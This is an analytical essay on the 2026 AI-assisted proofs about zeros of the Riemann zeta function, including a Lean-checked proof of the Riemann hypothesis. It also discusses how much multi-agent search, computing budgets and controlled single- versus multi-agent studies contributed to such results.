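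The work was divided differently than in August. Alpöge is a number theorist, and by his own account he chose the simpler problem to imitate and guided Claude to the right setting before it got ahead of him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report by Konstantin Kakaes, which describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Alpöge's timeline of the argument is shorter, from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz traces its first entry to an announcement by OpenAI. The release included no transcript or agent count like those from August, so outsiders cannot compare how Claude was organised in the two projects.

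There is little sign that the proof used the August theorem. Neither the rank–trace inequality nor Montgomery's sum over pairs of zeros appears in the summaries in the atlas of the proof or on the website of Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Alpöge spent part of August on the earlier argument, so it may have influenced him indirectly.

Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's August statement that it did not expect "the techniques Claude used" to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On the available evidence this was right, because the November proof took a different route. But anyone who took the statement as a forecast about Claude would have been wrong within four months. Many experts would have made the same mistake. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,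 2026) reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

### A proof that nobody had read

In August the Lean code came with a paper that mathematicians could read, but in November there was only the code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check in which every file compiled and an independently written kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

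On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems and passed all six kernels that Rubinstein ran on it.

Mathematicians were impressed by the result but unhappy with its form. Torres reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code himself, called it "an historic moment", and that Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected the proof to hold up but thought extracting the ideas would take years. Tao put it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

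The second version of Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove. The Lean code proves the theorem, but no text yet explains the whole argument.

This also affects the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the prize requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

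### What remains of the August bound

The Riemann hypothesis places every zero on the critical line, so it implies the part of the August theorem that places two thirds of them there. It does not cover whether the zeros are simple or distinct, so those parts of the theorem need a separate comparison.

They have also been overtaken by two results that assumed the hypothesis and now hold unconditionally. Bui and Heath-Brown showed in 2013 that if the hypothesis is true, at least 19/27 of the zeros are simple. The August paper builds on their result to give a conditional figure of 85.08% for distinct zeros.

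| Proportion of zeros proved to be | Before August 2026 | August | October | After the November proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On the critical line | 41.7% | 67.25% | 67.35% | 100% (every zero) |
| Simple and on the line | 40.75% | 67.25% | 67.35% | 70.37% |
| Distinct | over 70% | 83.62% | 83.9% | 85.08% |

The August method's main advantage was that it did not need the Riemann hypothesis. For the zeta function and Dirichlet *L*-functions, that advantage lasted just over three months. It could still matter for related functions whose own version of the hypothesis remains unproved, if someone can adapt the calculation with primes to them. It is still unknown whether all the zeros of the zeta function are simple. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* continues the work on this question and cites both the August paper and the November announcement.

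## How much the number of agents mattered

Anthropic has published one successful search, with one arrangement of agents. The logs show which subagents contributed to the August theorem, but not whether ten subagents would have been enough or whether one agent could have found it alone.

### What separate agents made possible

Launching many attempts raised the chance that one of them would leave something worth reusing. R4 had been working on a different problem, but its failure later gave the coordinator the starting point for E2's brief. Nobody could have known in advance that this failure would be more useful than N5's or D1's. The agents' results still had to be connected, and the coordinator could do that because it received every report.

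New agents also abandoned plans that turned out to be wrong. The coordinator told E2 to limit the negative directions and steered E2-pairs towards higher moments, and both subagents dropped the advice. A new instance may find the coordinator's opinion easier to reject because it doesn't carry the reasoning that led to it. But both briefs stated the coordinator's conclusions at length, and each subagent had more than three hours to test them on a single problem. The coordinator might have corrected itself if it had spent the same time.

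The need for separate instances is clearest in the review. Referee Y had to prove the rank–trace inequality before reading the existing proof, and an agent can't do that once the proof is in its context. This supports using a handful of instances, but more referees of the same kind may add little. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The comparison is loose because the August checkers mostly examined different parts of the argument, but their agreement was still weaker evidence than agreement among eight unrelated mathematicians would have been.

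### What fewer agents might have done

Two subagents supplied the key steps, and half of the sixty launches produced nothing that the paper used. A session with only R4, E2, E2-pairs and the eight checkers would have had eleven subagents. But choosing those eleven would have required hindsight, so the search needed more than that.

The successful work was largely sequential. E2 started from R4's files, and E2-pairs started from E2's proof and the referees' verdicts, so a hundred extra agents at the beginning would not have shortened the sequence.

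Running agents side by side mainly saved time. The whole session took a little over two days, whereas the 58 runs would have taken almost nine days one after another if each had lasted as long as E2's. Instances working one at a time could also have started each task with an empty memory, read the earlier files and reviewed proofs blind. The record is therefore stronger evidence for the value of repeated fresh starts than for the value of running many agents at once.

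One long conversation would be a harder test, because every failed approach would have to fit in the same limited context. Anthropic has published neither kind of run with a budget of 31 million output tokens, so nobody can separate the effect of using many agents from the effect of using more computation.

### New proofs, but no rerun

No team appears to have published an attempt to repeat the search with another model or fewer agents. Mathematicians have instead found new proofs of the theorem, which show how many of the original techniques it needs.

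Lamzouri's paper, dated a month after Anthropic's announcement, replaced the matrix with a single inequality: the number of simple zeros on the line is at least twice the number of zeros, minus the sum over pairs. In the example of 1,200 zeros, the bound is 2 × 1,200 − 1,600 = 800. Lamzouri, one mathematician starting from the finished theorem, also drew two conclusions that the sixty agents and the later instances had not stated. At least 88.76% of the zeros are simple or on the line (or both), and the average of the proportion that are simple and the proportion on the line is at least 83.62%.

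*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, November 2026) derives the 67.25% bound from two papers written around 2000. One, by Bombieri, contains the method of counting directions. The other, by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, computes Montgomery's sum without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, about two decades before the paper by Aryan that Alpöge and Furman credit.

Bombieri, Murty and Zaharescu were all at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 2000. Bombieri lectured there on his work while Murty and Zaharescu were finishing theirs. Ye shows that the two papers together were enough to prove the theorem, 26 years before Claude found it.

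Both new proofs are evidence that one person, and probably one agent, can hold the entire argument in mind. They are much weaker evidence about how hard the argument was to find, because Lamzouri and Ye already knew the answer and roughly why it was true. The Princeton story suggests that the difficult part was seeing that two known methods could be combined. More agents could help with that by trying more combinations, but only if one of them, or the coordinator, sees both methods.

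### Other large projects of 2026

Other projects used very different amounts of computation. The figures for OpenAI and Purdue come from Gusev and Bernal Neira, and those for Fermat's Last Theorem come from Anthropic's announcement of that project.

| Project | Agents | Duration | Output tokens | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: zeros of the zeta function | About 1,000 in the first session, 60 in the second | 54 hours for the second session | 31 million for both | Short messages from a non-mathematician |
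| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About 130 billion | Origin of the ideas disputed |
| Anthropic: Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion | Occasional high-level instructions |
| Purdue: optimization and physical science | Thousands over all runs | A few weeks | Not measured | Choice of field and rules of procedure, no scientific ideas |

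OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. They wrote about 4,200 times as many tokens as the agents in both August sessions. OpenAI used more agents, and each wrote more on average. The average OpenAI agent wrote 13 million tokens, while the August subagents can't have averaged much more than half a million.

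Gusev and Bernal Neira place OpenAI's run and their own on one curve, where more computation produces harder results. That is plausible for a fixed model, but these projects used different models on different problems, and the August theorem was a major result that took a tiny fraction of the tokens OpenAI used. How well a problem suits the available methods may matter as much as the amount of computation.

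The Fermat project is a better example of work that needs many agents. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem, and the agents had to translate a simplified version of that proof into Lean. They could divide the job into about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Lean checked each one. Even so, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

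The project recovered when the agents began using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. Agents could use the map to choose their next task and search for results to reuse. The August session had no such map and relied on its coordinator and report files instead. That was manageable with five or six subagents at work but might not have been with thousands.

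Some formalizations can be done at a smaller scale. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

Projects differ in human guidance as much as in the number of agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge worked together for about a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that by mid-August this work had produced proofs, verified in Lean, that two systems of fluid equations related to Navier–Stokes can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge were extending a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for irregular forces, so their agents had a kind of mathematical direction that Sumner did not supply in August. An expert who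 can rule out bad approaches may replace many exploratory agents, so the number of agents is hard to interpret without knowing who directed them.

### What the search would cost

The August model was unreleased and had no list price, but an outside estimate for OpenAI's run, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, gives a rough rate. The estimate is that the run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars at September list prices, including input tokens. If "several" means three, the rate is between $23 and $77 per million output tokens.

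At those rates, 31 million output tokens would cost roughly $700 to $2,400. This assumes that prices have not changed much since September, that Claude would have cost about as much as OpenAI's model, and that the two runs had a similar ratio of input to output. Each $10 increase in the price per million output tokens would add $310.

Anthropic reports 2,400 commands in the second session but not the number of input tokens, which could be large. Each time an agent runs a command, the model processes the conversation so far again, and the provider charges for it. If the conversation averaged 100,000 tokens at each command, the input would total 240 million tokens, almost eight times the output of both sessions. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1,200. Providers charge much less for text they have stored from the previous step, and at a tenth of the price the input would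 cost $120.

The first session's share of the output is also unknown. If the thousand early agents wrote half of it, the second session alone would cost half as much. Someone repeating the work could arguably leave out the first session, since Anthropic's long account traces neither key argument to it. These figures exclude the time people spent checking the proof and any unsuccessful searches on other problems.

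List prices can also be far from what a user pays. The Purdue researchers spent $800 a month on subscriptions, but their use in the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at metered rates.

Even a total of several thousand dollars is much less than it costs to employ a mathematician for a few months. When an attempt costs tens of dollars, a coordinator can afford to make many that will probably fail, which weakens the complaint that half of the launches were wasted.

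### Experiments with equal budgets

Controlled studies can separate the effect of using several agents from that of extra computation, although none of those below involved a search for a new proof. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested four models on questions that required combining several facts. Depending on the design, the agents either worked through a sequence of steps, divided up subtasks, took different roles, debated, or answered independently before a judge chose an answer.

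With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average. Debate, the best group design, reached 38.8%, and independent answers with a judge reached 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent improved only to 42.6%, and three group designs reached 42.0% to 42.3%. The design with independent answers gained almost nine percentage points from the larger budget. The study is good evidence against using groups by default on such questions, but its results at the largest budgets are close to a tie.

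Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let *C* be everything in its context, *M* the messages that a group passes on, and *Y* the correct answer. Since the messages are made from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer:

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

The symbol *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The single agent can lose its advantage if it uses its context badly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words, agents working in sequence did better than one agent. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

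The effect of using several agents varies much more on tasks that require tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four group designs in 260 configurations, using the same tools and prompts throughout and matching the total number of steps. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent, from the worst group design to the best.

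| Task | Change with several agents |
|---|---:|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a game | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis benefited from having more agents because they could examine regulatory filings, news and other material separately and then combine what they found. In the planning game, each move depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three steps. A group assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which used up the budget without helping.

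Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide. The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only twenty problems.

### How far the experiments apply to a proof

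Each step of a proof depends on earlier ones, as in the planning game, so ten agents that each wrote a tenth of the rank–trace argument would probably have done worse than E2-pairs did alone. But the August coordinator gave each subagent an entire approach to explore, which is closer to the financial task, and nearly every subagent followed its approach from beginning to end.

The information theorem has little bearing on mathematics. The axioms and the statement of a theorem determine whether a proof exists, so in this sense the first prompt contained all the information the agents needed. They lacked the reasoning to get from the statement to a proof. Fresh agents can supply more reasoning even with less information than the coordinator has.

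Average scores are also a poor guide to a search that needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of finding a proof, thirty attempts would succeed about 45% of the time and sixty about 70%. The August attempts were not independent, because later ones built on earlier ones. The calculation would also be the same for one agent that made sixty fresh attempts in a row, so it supports making more attempts, not necessarily using more agents.

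Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognise the successful one. In Tran and Kiela's error analysis, one Gemini model answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly as a single agent and 337 as a sequence of agents, and at least one of the two was right on 461. Running both and using a perfect checker to choose between their answers could therefore have raised the success rate from 33% to 39%, whereas doubling the single agent's budget raised it by less than half a percentage point. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because referees can examine a proof and Lean can check it.

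The models in both studies are much weaker than the one Anthropic used in August. If the 45% pattern also holds for mathematics, a stronger model might gain nothing from sixty agents on a theorem of this difficulty, because it could often find the proof alone. Large groups would then be most useful on problems where a single agent still almost always fails.
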